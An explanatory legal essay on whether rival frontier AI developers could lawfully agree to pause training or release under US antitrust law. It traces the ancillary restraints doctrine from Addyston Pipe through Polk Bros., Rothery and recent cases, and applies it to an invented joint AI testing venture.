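# Ancillary Restraints and Joint Ventures as a Legal Basis for a Frontier AI Pause

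## A pause among rival AI developers and the antitrust rules it meets

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A pause is an agreement between such companies to stop, delay or slow the training of models, their release, or both. Antitrust law, which protects competition between firms, usually prohibits agreements between rivals to produce less, and a pause resembles one. But the law also allows some limits on competition when a lawful joint project needs them. Developers that could not safely sign a standalone agreement to pause might therefore still be able to accept limits on training or release as part of a joint venture, such as a common laboratory for testing models. How far the law allows this depends on a line of American and European cases, nearly all from other trades, including iron pipe, removal vans, petrol and college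 football.

### What a pause would restrict

Training is the long computation in which a model learns from data, and release is the point at which customers can first use it. A limit on release keeps a finished model off the market for a time but lets its developer continue building the successor, while a limit on training delays the successor itself. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, proposed a limit on training in a 2023 open letter that asked all laboratories to stop training runs for six months. The lawyer Nicholas Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the letter but no laboratory stopped.

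By 2026 some of the developers were asking for something similar, usually under the name "pacing". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), head of the developer Anthropic, uses "pacing" to mean a slower rate of progress that gives companies time to make their models safe. He expressly does not mean a halt to training.

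Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gives the proponents' reason why rivals would have to agree on a pause rather than each slow down alone. One company could pause tomorrow, but another would take the lead and the world would gain little time. If the new leader is also the least careful company, everyone may be less safe than before. A worthwhile pause would therefore need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions.

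A pause would require each developer to be able to check on the others. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, as Anthropic puts it, and a developer that trains in secret while the others pause could take the lead. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who decides disputes. Felstead traces the general argument to a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and others, which described safety as a collective action problem in which all developers would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting.

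### The scheme of Alaga and Schuett

The most developed design for such a pause comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who published *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. They tie the pause to test results instead of to a date. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.
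2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it (fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model). The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice of the failure. They too stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and the developers put precautions in place.
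5. Developers resume the work only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Most of the antitrust trouble is in step 3, where a company stops work because a rival's model failed, even though its own did not. A company that holds back its own faulty model raises less concern, because any careful manufacturer would do the same.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways of getting developers to do this, and their legal risks differ considerably. Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself, under public pressure but without any commitment. Felstead sees little antitrust concern because there is no agreement to challenge. The pausing agreement is at the other end of the range. It is a contract in which the developers promise one another to commission outside tests, give notice of failures and pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat the contract as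 a plain limit on output and condemn it per se, without considering its effects or the reasons for it.

The mutual auditor version falls between these. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor, and none signs one with another developer. The auditor tests all their models, and each developer promises the auditor to pause when its own model fails or when the auditor reports that another developer's has. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct contract, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective and leave no room for discretion. Separate contracts don't remove the antitrust problem, though, because one firm's failed test still restricts another firm's output. The remaining version, a pause that a statute or regulation requires, avoids the problem because a company that obeys a legal command is not conspiring with its rivals.

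Felstead's ranking relies on analogies to older cases about output, not on a decision about an AI pause, and a judge could rule differently. It is harder to dispute Felstead's point that commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defectors, which would make a pause hold, are also what a plaintiff would use to prove an agreement and its terms. A voluntary pause is the safest legally, but the proponents themselves say it would achieve the least.

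### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The underlying rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute of 1890, which outlaws every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Courts have long read these words more narrowly than their literal meaning. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. American Express Co.* (2018), a case about credit card fees, Section 1 forbids only unreasonable restraints. A literal reading would outlaw almost any commercial contract, since a promise to sell a ton of steel to one buyer restrains the seller from selling it to another.

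Section 1 requires an agreement before the question of reasonableness arises. The agreement need not be written or signed; an understanding between two competitors is enough. Rivals who watch each other and act alike without an understanding do not violate Section 1, as Felstead notes, citing *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). He illustrates the distinction with OpenAI's promise in its charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. A promise only to "stop competing" might have counted as one company's decision. Assistance is different because the other project presumably has to accept it, and OpenAI writes that it would work out the details in "case-by-case agreements". Whether public statements can amount to an agreement is at issue in the lawsuit over an alleged AI slowdown described in Fortune's *Lawsuit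 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Once there is an agreement, whether it survives depends heavily on how closely the court examines it. The per se rule, the harshest treatment, applies to a small group of restraints that, in the words the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in *American Express*, "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Nearly all are horizontal, meaning they are agreements between competitors rather than between a supplier and its customer. A defendant in a per se case may not argue that its agreement did no harm or served a good cause. Courts accept that they will occasionally condemn a harmless agreement because the rule spares them an inquiry into each one's effects.

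In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court said that courts would ordinarily hold both price fixing and agreements among competitors to limit output illegal per se. The two practices are closely related. If the sellers in a market together supply less, buyers compete for what is left and the price rises, so rivals can raise prices by agreeing only on quantity. A pause has the outward form of an agreement to limit output, because competitors agree on when they will not bring products to market.

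A pause on training is not a perfect example of an output restriction. A developer that has paused can keep selling its existing models to as many customers as it likes, so in one sense its output has not fallen. It withholds the better model that would have come next. Felstead's definition of an output restriction is broad enough to cover this, because it includes limits on development as well as on production and supply. A plaintiff could also describe the harm as a loss of quality or innovation. A limit on release is closer to the textbook case, because the product already exists and the agreement keeps it from buyers.

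*Board of Regents* also shows that the per se rule does not always apply to output limits. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, had adopted a plan that capped the number of football games on television. This was price fixing and output limitation between competitors, yet the U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule. Football teams cannot offer a season of games unless they agree on some things, such as the rules of play, so the Court considered the NCAA's justifications for the plan before striking it down. Felstead adds that judges may also decline to apply the per se rule to a type of arrangement they have little experience with, which a frontier AI pause plainly is.

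The rule of reason is the ordinary treatment, and most antitrust cases get it. *American Express* describes it as a sequence in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive reason for the restraint, such as a better product or a new one.
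3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means could reasonably achieve the same benefit.

Plaintiffs can get past the first step with direct or indirect evidence. Direct evidence is proof that output fell, prices rose or quality dropped. Indirect evidence is proof that the defendants have market power, the ability to raise prices profitably by restricting output, together with some evidence that the restraint harms competition. The step is a real obstacle. In *American Express*, the federal government and several states challenged a term that stopped shops from steering customers toward cards with lower fees. They proved that fees to shops had risen but lost because the U.S. Supreme Court wanted proof of harm to shops and cardholders taken together. That restraint was vertical, however, between a card company and the shops that accept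 its cards. The Court noted that in earlier cases it had found harm from agreements between competitors without needing a precise definition of the market, so plaintiffs who attack a pause would start from a better position.

The second step is the uncertain one for a pause, since courts have been cool toward public safety as a reason for limiting competition.

The quick look is a shortened inquiry that falls between the per se rule and the full rule of reason. A court may use it when someone with only a rudimentary grasp of economics could see that the arrangement would hurt customers. The plaintiff then skips most of the proof about markets and market power, and the defendant must justify the arrangement at once. It remains an exception. In *NCAA v. Alston*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2021) accepted that a quick look is sometimes enough but applied the full rule of reason to the case.

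### Who can sue, and for what

A developer considering a pause cannot resolve its antitrust risk with one regulator, because several parties can sue. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, the two federal antitrust agencies, can both bring civil cases. State attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents, or under their own state's antitrust law. Private parties can also sue, and according to the Federal Trade Commission, businesses and individuals seeking damages bring most antitrust suits.

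Private plaintiffs who win recover treble damages, which are three times the loss they prove. If a pause cost a class of subscribers $100 million, the developers would owe them $300 million. Felstead expects that the prospect of years of litigation, with one class action after another, would worry a company's lawyers even if the company might eventually win.

Criminal charges are also possible, though only the Department of Justice can bring them. Prosecutors use them against naked cartels, which are agreements between rivals that have no purpose beyond limiting competition. The department's manual lists price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Under the manual, the agreement is the whole offence, so prosecutors need not show that anyone carried it out. The list does not name output limits, but a bare agreement to hold back production closely resembles the practices on it.

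Because so many parties can sue, government support would only partly protect companies. The two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, favors new ones that cover safety research. But guidelines describe only how the federal agencies intend to use their own powers. They would not stop a private plaintiff or a claim under state law, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes. A bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would go further and protect coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. Companies would have to notify the Department of Justice beforehand and prove that they acted in good faith and only to address risks that the bill lists.

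It is harder to say how much the fear of liability holds developers back. Chris Meserole, who runs the industry body Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers. But Meserole represents an industry that would like the law clarified, and Just Security concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies apart. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in 2025, though only models that were already public.

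### The example venture

An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is subordinate and reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project. Courts judge the restraint and the project together under the rule of reason, instead of condemning the restraint per se.

To see what this could do for a pause, it helps to have one set of facts to hold against every test. The venture that follows is invented, and so are its figures. Four frontier developers jointly own a body that tests their models for dangerous capabilities and carries out safety research for all of them. Together the four earn 80% of the world's revenue from frontier models. The remaining 20% goes to developers that have not joined and have promised nothing. The four members have agreed to these limits:

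1. No member may use the venture's confidential findings to build capabilities, that is, to make its own models more powerful.
2. No member may release a model while the venture is testing it, for up to 60 days.
3. After a failed test, the developer of the model and any members with similar models stop developing them until they have fixed the fault.
4. For 12 months no member may train a model with more computing than its largest so far, whatever the tests show.

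Clause 2 roughly resembles a request in an executive order that developers give the government 30 days with a new model before release. Just Security, which mentions the order, reports that 90 days had been under discussion. Clause 3 is a reduced form of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, without the ban on publishing related research.

Clause 4 limits each member's training runs during the year to the size of its largest run so far. The limit applies without a trigger and does not depend on any test result. A member whose largest run took 100 units of computing may train as many models as it likes, provided that none takes more than 100.

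## Addyston Pipe (1898) and the difference between naked and ancillary restraints

The distinction between ancillary restraints, which serve a joint project, and naked restraints, which only limit competition, comes from the Sixth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Addyston Pipe & Steel Co.* (1898). In December 1894, six cast-iron pipe foundries in Ohio, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama agreed to stop competing with one another for orders, most of which came from cities and from gas and water companies. The federal government sued them under the Sherman Act. William Howard Taft, then a circuit judge and later president and chief justice, wrote the court's opinion.

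### The pipe makers' association

The six companies divided the country into "free" and "pay" territory. Each member sold as it liked in the free territory, the northeastern states where rival foundries were close to the customers. In the other 36 states and territories, a member that won an order paid a per-ton "bonus" into a common fund, which the members later shared out. They also reserved certain cities for one member each, such as Atlanta for the Anniston foundry and New Orleans for the Chattanooga foundry.

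The fixed bonuses failed to raise prices except in the reserved cities, so in June 1895 the members began holding a private auction for each job. When a customer asked for bids, a committee of the association set the price the customer would pay. The job then went to the member that offered the largest bonus. The other members protected the winner by sending the customer higher bids, so that the public bidding looked real.

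The members did not need an auction for the reserved cities, but they staged the bidding there in the same way. In February 1896 the water department of St. Louis asked for bids on 2,800 tons of pipe. St. Louis was reserved for the Howard-Harrison company of Bessemer, Alabama. The association set the price at $24 a ton and the bonus at $6.50. Howard-Harrison's vice president wrote to the other members that "it will be necessary to have two outside bidders". Two of them bid $24.37 and $24.57, and Howard-Harrison won at $24.

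According to the Sixth Circuit, the Chattanooga foundry could have delivered the same pipe for $17 to $18 a ton and still made a profit. St. Louis therefore overpaid by $16,800 to $19,600 on a $67,200 order. The bonus was $18,200, so roughly the whole overcharge went into the common fund for the members to divide. Howard-Harrison kept $17.50 a ton, about what it would have received from an honest bid.

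The fund also paid members for staying idle. In a letter of January 1896, the Chattanooga company calculated that if it sold nothing in pay territory all year, it might still collect $3.50 to $5 a ton on its quota of 40,000 tons, or $140,000 to $200,000 in total.

### Taft's argument

The pipe makers admitted that the association existed. They argued that it would have been valid at common law, the judge-made rules that English and American courts had developed before the statute, and that Congress had not meant to forbid what the common law allowed. They also said that they had no more than 30% of the country's capacity and had only saved themselves from ruinous competition, at prices fair to everyone. The trial judge had dismissed the government's case in 1897. The historian William Letwin (1959) explains in *The First Decade of the Sherman Act* that the judge relied mainly on a recent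 ruling that put manufacturing outside the Act, but also saw no proof that the association's average prices were unreasonable.

A few weeks after the trial court's decision, the Supreme Court held in *Trans-Missouri*, a railroad case, that the Act covered restraints of trade whether or not they were reasonable. Taft could have simply relied on that holding. He mentioned it, but then made the harder argument that the association would have failed at common law too.

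At common law an unreasonable restraint of trade was void, so courts would not enforce it, but signing one was not a crime and the people it harmed could not sue. Taft read the Sherman Act as making these same contracts subject to criminal penalties, damages and injunctions. The case therefore depended on which contracts the common law had refused to enforce.

English courts had at first refused to enforce any promise not to trade. A man who gave up his trade might end up living on public charity, and whoever received the promise was rid of a competitor and closer to a monopoly. But a complete ban harmed trade as well. A baker could not sell his business for what it was worth if the buyer feared that he would open another bakery across the street. So the courts began to make exceptions, which Taft sorted into five classes:

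1. The seller of a business or other property promises not to compete with the buyer in a way that destroys the value of what he sold.
2. A partner who leaves a firm promises not to compete with it.
3. A partner promises not to compete with the firm while the partnership lasts.
4. The buyer of property promises not to use it against the business that the seller has kept.
5. An employee promises not to compete with the employer after leaving, because he could misuse what he learned in confidence.

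A lease could also support a promise of this kind. Taft accepted that a Milwaukee warehouse owner who leased his building to a grain dealer might validly promise not to store wheat in the city himself. But in the case he was discussing, the city's grain dealers had signed many such leases to control the whole wheat market, and Taft thought the Wisconsin court was wrong to uphold the scheme.

From these examples he drew the general rule that courts could enforce a restraint only if it was "merely ancillary to the main purpose of a lawful contract" and necessary to protect one party's legitimate benefit from that contract. The main purpose gives the parties a reason for the restraint and shows how far it may go. Someone who buys a bakery in one town needs protection from the seller in that town. If the seller had to promise never to bake anywhere in England, he would lose his livelihood and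 the buyer would gain nothing, so the promise would be void. But courts had enforced promises with no geographical limit where the business itself extended everywhere.

The pipe makers' restraint served no contract of this kind. They had not sold one another a business or formed a partnership. Each gave up its freedom to bid and received only the others' promise to do the same. Taft held that such an agreement was void at common law and therefore illegal under the Act. He did not call such restraints "naked"; Rooney (2021) credits the contrast between "naked and ancillary restraints" to Robert Bork, a later judge and antitrust scholar.

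### Why reasonable prices were no defence

When a bakery is sold, a judge can compare the seller's promise not to compete with the protection the buyer needs. When rivals merely agree not to compete, the judge has nothing to compare the promise with and must rely on a personal opinion about how much competition is good for the country. Taft wrote that courts that had done this had "set sail on a sea of doubt", and he refused to follow them.

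Taft also reasoned that the agreement gave the companies the power to charge unreasonable prices, whether or not they had used it yet. He quoted a New York judge who had warned, in a case about coal dealers in Lockport, that if plaintiffs had to prove actual harm to the public each time, they would rarely win, even when the harm seemed clear.

Taft then answered the question anyway. Chattanooga pipe cost at most $15 a ton, including a fair profit, and the foundry could have delivered it to Atlanta for $17 to $18, but the association's rules barred it from bidding below $24.25 there. The companies could charge this much with under a third of national capacity because iron pipe is expensive to move. Eastern foundries paid $2 to $6 a ton more in freight to reach most of pay territory, so the association could raise its prices by nearly that much without being undercut.

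### The Supreme Court in 1899

The companies appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost again in *Addyston Pipe and Steel Company v. United States* (1899). Much of Justice Rufus Peckham's opinion concerns the Constitution. The companies argued that Congress could not interfere with private contracts between citizens, and that they were manufacturers and did not engage in interstate commerce. Peckham rejected both arguments. But the Court narrowed the injunction, because federal law did not then reach agreements about pipe that a foundry made and delivered within one state.

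Peckham was more cautious than Taft about prices. He adopted Taft's finding that the prices were unreasonable, so he did not have to decide whether reasonable prices would have been a defence. Bork (1965), in *The Rule of Reason and the Per Se Concept*, thinks Peckham may have done this to win over colleagues who had dissented in *Trans-Missouri*.

Peckham did not use the word "ancillary" either. He distinguished contracts that restrain interstate trade directly from those that do so "as a mere incident to other and innocent purposes". Bork considers this the same test in different words.

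### The dispute over Taft's reading of the common law

Taft presented his rule as a summary of old law, but several precedents contradicted it. An English court had upheld an agreement among three trunk makers to divide England into districts. The Privy Council had been willing to accept four stevedoring firms' division of work in the port of Melbourne, and a Canadian court had approved a combination of salt companies. Taft set these cases aside as mistaken or as outweighed by later American decisions. Letwin calls this a "pruning operation" on the common law. Many commentators, and English judges especially, thought that the common law had by then come to care more about freedom of contract than about competition.

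Bork agreed that Taft's account was "partial and inaccurate" as a description of the common law, and believed that Taft knew it. He suspected that Taft was telling the Supreme Court how to read the Sherman Act "in the guise of an interpretation of the common law".

Bork admired the result all the same, because he saw in it a theory of efficiency. Two people who form a partnership stop competing with each other, but they also combine their money and effort and may produce more than they could apart. A promise not to compete with the partnership helps them do so. A cartel, as Bork defined it, removes competition without creating any efficiency. On this reading, Taft's test is whether a restraint helps the parties produce something. This reading was very influential. Alan Meese's *Economic Subversive* (2012) credits Bork with "rehabilitat[ing]" Taft's distinction.

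Sanjukta Paul disputes the history that Taft and Bork relied on. *Recovering the Moral Economy Foundations of the Sherman Act* (2021) argues that the common law tried to separate beneficial coordination from harmful coordination and to keep competition fair, not to promote competition for its own sake. Paul also doubts that the old cases condemned loose agreements between independent firms as a class. If Paul is right, an agreement between rivals to slow down would not be suspect merely because rivals made it. Meese has more confidence in the old law, and writes in *Justice Scalia and Sherman Act Textualism* (2017) that by 1890 it defined "with some precision" which contracts the courts would not enforce.

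Paul's history is unlikely to help defend a pause in court. Judges have built more than a century of decisions on Taft's distinction, and a trial judge will not abandon it because Taft treated an old case about trunks unfairly. Bork's other criticism, that Taft never adequately defined which main purposes can justify a restraint, matters more in practice. Taft wrote that his five classes were not a complete list, but a jointly owned laboratory for testing AI models is very different from a bakery, and later courts had to restate the test for modern joint ventures, notably in *Polk Bros.* (1985) and *Rothery* (1986).

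### Clause 4 without a venture

If the four developers never created the example venture and signed only clause 4, the 12-month limit on the size of training runs, that clause would be a naked restraint under Taft's test. The developers would share no laboratory or research, and none would have sold anything to another. Each would make its promise in exchange for the other three promises, as Taft found in all the agreements he classed with the pipe makers'.

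Clause 4 alone has no main contract, so a judge also has no way to tell whether it goes too far. Clause 2 delays a release while the venture tests the model, so a judge can ask how long a test takes and whether 60 days is more than it needs. But to decide whether clause 4's pause should last six months or two years, a judge would have to decide how fast AI ought to advance, which is the sort of question Taft thought judges should not take on.

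The developers' agreement could be condemned even though they have fixed no prices and deceived no one. Taft condemned the pipe makers' agreement without relying on their fake bids, which he then treated as an additional ground for finding a conspiracy. Continuing to sell their existing models would not be enough to protect the developers either. The pipe makers never stopped selling pipe, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that a restraint need not suppress a trade altogether. It is enough that the parties limit one another's freedom to do business in the ordinary way. The four developers also have 80% of their market's revenue, a far larger share than the pipe makers had of theirs.

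The developers' best argument is that they want to prevent a catastrophe, and no developer could do so by slowing down alone. The pipe makers made a similar argument, that competition was ruining them all and only a joint agreement could stop it. Taft answered that the association was void "however great the necessity" for it. The developers can reply that the pipe makers feared for their own profits, whereas a dangerous AI model threatens everyone. This is a large moral difference, but it does not satisfy Taft's test. The test requires a contract whose main purpose is something other than restraining competition, such as a sale or a partnership, because only then can a judge see what the restraint protects and how much protection is necessary. A goal such as safety is not enough, since the pipe makers could also have named a goal.

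Earlier courts had condemned agreements whose parties were not trying to raise prices. Taft cited a case in which Iowa grocers who found it a nuisance to deal in butter agreed to leave the trade to one specialist. The court held their agreement invalid. Peckham wrote that when a contract directly restrains interstate trade, it does not matter whether the parties intended that effect.

One decision of the period, *Anderson v. United States* (1898), gives the developers some support. Peckham upheld the rules of an association of Kansas City cattle traders who refused to deal with traders outside it. The members said they aimed to raise standards of honesty in the business, and Peckham regarded any effect on interstate trade as indirect. A developer could likewise describe clause 4 as a standard of good conduct. Bork thought Peckham was wrong, since an agreement to avoid "unethical" methods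 removes one kind of competition and produces no efficiency in return. Even if *Anderson* was right, the association was open to every trader who accepted its rules, and the rules did not limit how many cattle a member could buy, whereas clause 4 limits what frontier developers compete on.

Even if a court applied the full rule of reason because the agreement is so unfamiliar, the developers would have to show that safety counts as a justification, and *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) has made that harder.

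They also could not cure the problem by founding a small laboratory and attaching clause 4 to its charter. Taft described cases in which businessmen formed real partnerships or made real sales as part of a plan to monopolize a trade. In those cases, he wrote, the restraint had become the main purpose and the partnership or sale was ancillary.

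## Polk Bros. (1985) and Rothery (1986): the modern test for an ancillary restraint

In the mid-1980s two federal appeals courts adapted Taft's rule to more modern kinds of cooperation. In *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985), Judge Frank Easterbrook of the Seventh Circuit applied it to two retailers that shared a building. In *Rothery Storage & Van Co. v. Atlas Van Lines, Inc.* (1986), Bork applied it to a network of moving companies. He was by then a judge on the D.C. Circuit and could write his reading of Taft into law. Gregory Werden, then senior economic counsel in the Justice Department's antitrust division, wrote in *The Ancillary Restraints Doctrine after Dagher* (2007) that Bork's opinion may be the most prominent modern statement of the doctrine.

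### Two shops in one building

Polk Bros. sold appliances and home furnishings, and Forest City sold lumber, tools and building materials. In 1972 they discussed sharing land that Polk owned in Burbank, Illinois. Polk built a single building there, divided by a partition, with two entrances and a shared parking lot. Together the stores could offer nearly everything needed to furnish and maintain a home.

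Each company feared that the other would start selling the same goods, so they divided the products between them. Forest City promised not to sell major appliances or furniture. Polk promised not to sell lumber, tools, paint, plumbing supplies and other items. Both could sell some products, such as snow blowers and gas heaters. When Forest City bought its part of the property in 1978, the companies agreed that these promises would bind the land for 50 years.

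New managers took over Forest City in 1982 and wanted to end the covenant. Two of the company's three stores near Chicago sold large appliances, but advertising them was not profitable while the Burbank store could not sell them. Polk refused to release the company. In January 1983 Forest City declared the covenant invalid, and Polk sued for an injunction. Forest City began selling appliances while the case was pending. The trial judge denied the injunction, partly because he considered the covenant illegal per se under Illinois antitrust law, which follows the federal rules. Two retailers had divided a market, and federal courts condemn nearly all such agreements.

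Easterbrook disagreed. According to LexPlug's *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.*, a case brief for students, he regarded the covenant as essential to creating the joint store. The covenant prevented free riding, in which one party enjoys a benefit that another has paid for. If Polk advertised refrigerators and shoppers drove to Burbank to see them, Forest City could sell refrigerators next door without paying for the advertisements. A company that expects this will not want to share a building with the other.

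By 1983 the building was long finished, and the covenant's only visible effect was to keep Forest City from selling appliances. Easterbrook thought the covenant should be judged as of when it was made. He compared it to a salesman's promise not to compete with his employer after he leaves. By the time he leaves, the promise only restrains him, but when he was hired it allowed the employer to trust him with customer lists and trade secrets, which made the business more productive. A court must therefore ask whether the agreement "promoted enterprise and productivity at the time it was adopted". If it arguably did, the court applies the rule of reason instead of the per se rule. Forest City also lost under the rule of reason, because it had not shown that the two stores had market power.

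The trial judge had also reasoned that the covenant was not ancillary because it was an integral part of the venture. Easterbrook rejected this reasoning, as Werden notes. A restraint can be indispensable to a joint project and still be ancillary to it.

### The movers who used Atlas's name

Atlas Van Lines was the sixth largest household moving company in the United States. It worked through 490 agents, most of them independent local firms that found customers, packed their belongings and drove the trucks. Atlas set the rates, planned the routes, arranged return loads, trained drivers, insured the shipments and advertised nationally.

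Some of these agents also had their own federal licenses to move goods between states, so they could compete with Atlas. This mattered little for a long time, because licenses were hard to get and regulators made the agents charge Atlas's rates even on their own jobs. Deregulation removed both obstacles between 1979 and 1981. An agent could now take an interstate job for itself at a lower price, use Atlas's equipment and a crew that Atlas had trained, and pay Atlas nothing. Atlas might also be liable if something went wrong, since the agent appeared to be acting for Atlas.

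In February 1982 Atlas announced that it would drop any agent that continued to carry interstate loads on its own account. An agent could keep this business only by moving it into a separate company with a new name, and that company could not use the facilities or services of Atlas or its other agents. Eight present and former agents sued, calling the policy a group boycott.

Bork accepted that this was an agreement between competitors. The agents were separate companies that already competed with Atlas or could do so, and every agent that stayed had accepted the limit. But he saw the policy as a way to stop free riding. A van line that pays for training and advertising while its agents keep the revenue will spend less on both, and customers will get worse service than they would have been willing to pay for. The agents had admitted in their court papers that they benefited from Atlas's national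 image when they worked for themselves.

Under the test Bork then set out, a restraint must be "subordinate and collateral to a separate, legitimate transaction" to escape the per se rule. He explained that such a restraint makes the transaction more effective in achieving its purpose. Any part of the restraint that suppresses competition without creating efficiency is not ancillary. Atlas's policy passed because it made the van line more efficient by ending the free ride.

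The Supreme Court's decision in *Topco* (1972) stood in the way. It had applied the per se rule to 25 regional supermarket chains that jointly owned a private label and divided the territories in which each could sell it. Bork thought later decisions had "effectively overruled" *Topco* on this point. But an appeals court cannot overrule the Supreme Court, so a plaintiff attacking a joint venture can still cite the case. In 2007, Werden was still asking how to interpret the decision.

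Bork also relied heavily on Atlas's size. Atlas and its agents had at most 6% of the interstate moving market. If they cut their output to force prices up, competitors would take their customers, so Bork called such an attempt "little short of suicidal". He concluded that Atlas must have meant the policy to make its business more effective, since he could think of no other reason for it.

He went further in a footnote, writing that once it is clear that a restraint can only be meant to improve efficiency, business people, not judges, should decide how severe it should be. He also doubted that courts could directly weigh a restraint's harms against its benefits, and preferred rules about how large a venture may be.

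Judge Patricia Wald agreed that Atlas should win, but she did not think market share alone should decide such cases. She thought the trial judge had been right to weigh the policy's harms against its benefits, and that the Supreme Court had not yet made higher prices and lower output the only concerns of antitrust law. She was also uneasy about the 6% figure because the agents had offered evidence of separate regional markets, including one where Atlas's share was 60%.

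### The test in four steps

Combining the two opinions gives roughly this test:

1. The parties must have a lawful joint project that does something other than limit competition, such as offering a new product or a better service.
2. The limit must be subordinate and collateral to the project, which means that it helps the project to achieve its purpose and is not itself the purpose.
3. The limit must have been reasonably necessary to the project when the parties adopted it. Any part that restrains competition without helping the project fails.
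4. If the limit passes, a court judges it under the rule of reason, with particular attention to market power. If it fails, the court judges it separately from the project and may condemn it per se.

Bork illustrated the first step with lawyers' fees. Partners in a law firm may agree on what to charge because they practice together. But in *Goldfarb* (1975) the Supreme Court condemned a minimum fee schedule that applied to all the lawyers in Virginia, who had no joint practice.

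The date in the third step can be later than the start of the project. Polk and Forest City negotiated their covenant before they built anything, but Atlas imposed its policy on an existing network after deregulation created a new problem. An AI venture could likewise add a limit later, but its members would have to explain what the limit did for the venture when they added it.

Lawyers do not fully agree on the legal effect of passing the test. Taft treated ancillary restraints as lawful, and Werden finds traces of that view in some later cases. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp holds that an ancillary restraint is only presumed lawful, and that a plaintiff can rebut the presumption by proving market power and harm. Werden would have courts judge the restraint and the creation of the venture together. The members could then count all the venture's benefits in their favor, but a harmful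 restraint could make the whole venture unlawful.

### How necessary is "reasonably necessary"?

Bork did not want lower courts to "calibrate degrees of reasonable necessity", because a restraint's legality would then depend on exactly how efficient it was. Easterbrook's "arguably" is similarly lenient. Later courts have used different words, and the choice could matter for a restraint that is useful to a venture but not vital.

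The Sixth Circuit took a lenient view in *Medical Center at Elizabeth Place v. Atrium Health System* (2019). Four hospital systems operated under one company, and a smaller hospital accused them of organizing a boycott against it through their contracts with insurers and health care providers. Mintz's *Hospital Plaintiff's Reliance on a Per Se Antitrust Claim against Dominant Competitor* (2019), a law firm article, explains that the court had ruled on an earlier appeal that the defendants could not escape liability by calling themselves one firm. The smaller hospital still lost, by two votes to one. The majority considered it enough that the conduct was "plausibly related" to the venture's efficiency-enhancing purpose, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

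In *Aya Healthcare Services v. AMN Healthcare* (2021), the Ninth Circuit used the stricter-sounding phrase "reasonably necessary". AMN supplied hospitals with travel nurses, who take temporary assignments away from home. When it had more assignments than it could fill, it passed some to a competitor, Aya, which promised not to recruit AMN's employees. In 2015 Aya began soliciting AMN's recruiters, and the relationship broke down. Aya then sued, claiming its promise was an illegal restraint.

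The court held that the promise was ancillary. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the promise protected AMN's business while allowing the two companies to work together. Without it, AMN would have been less willing to share work with a company that might use the contact to take its staff. The promise would probably have passed under either wording, so the case does not show how much stricter the Ninth Circuit would be with a weaker justification.

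It is easier for a defendant to show that a restraint is plausibly related to a venture than that it is reasonably necessary. For a plausible relation, the defendant can give a sensible account of how the restraint helps the venture. For reasonable necessity, the defendant would ordinarily need evidence that the venture would have worked less well, or not at all, without the restraint. Neither standard requires proof that no milder restraint would have worked. Courts take up that question at the last stage of the rule of reason.

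### Who must prove it, and when

Easterbrook returned to the subject in *Deslandes v. McDonald's* (2023). Until recently every McDonald's franchise agreement barred the operator from hiring anyone who had worked for McDonald's or another franchise in the previous six months. Workers who had missed out on better-paid jobs at other restaurants sued. Justia's *Turner v. McDonald's USA LLC* (2023), a summary of the companion appeal, describes how the trial judge dismissed the case on the complaint alone. He reasoned that the clause was ancillary because it was part of a franchise agreement and every new restaurant increases output. He also reasoned that the workers could not win under the rule of reason, because they had not alleged that McDonald's and its franchises had power over the market for restaurant labor.

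The Seventh Circuit revived the former McDonald's workers' no-poach suit. A franchise agreement may well increase output, but that does not prove that its ban on hiring contributes to the increase. Bloomberg Law's *7th Cir. Revives Ex-McDonald's Workers' No-Poach Antitrust Suit* (2023) reports that Judge Easterbrook sent the trial judge several questions. One was whether the clause protected the restaurants' spending on training or let them capture the value of training that workers had paid for themselves. He also asked why the ban covered the whole country and lasted as long as it did.

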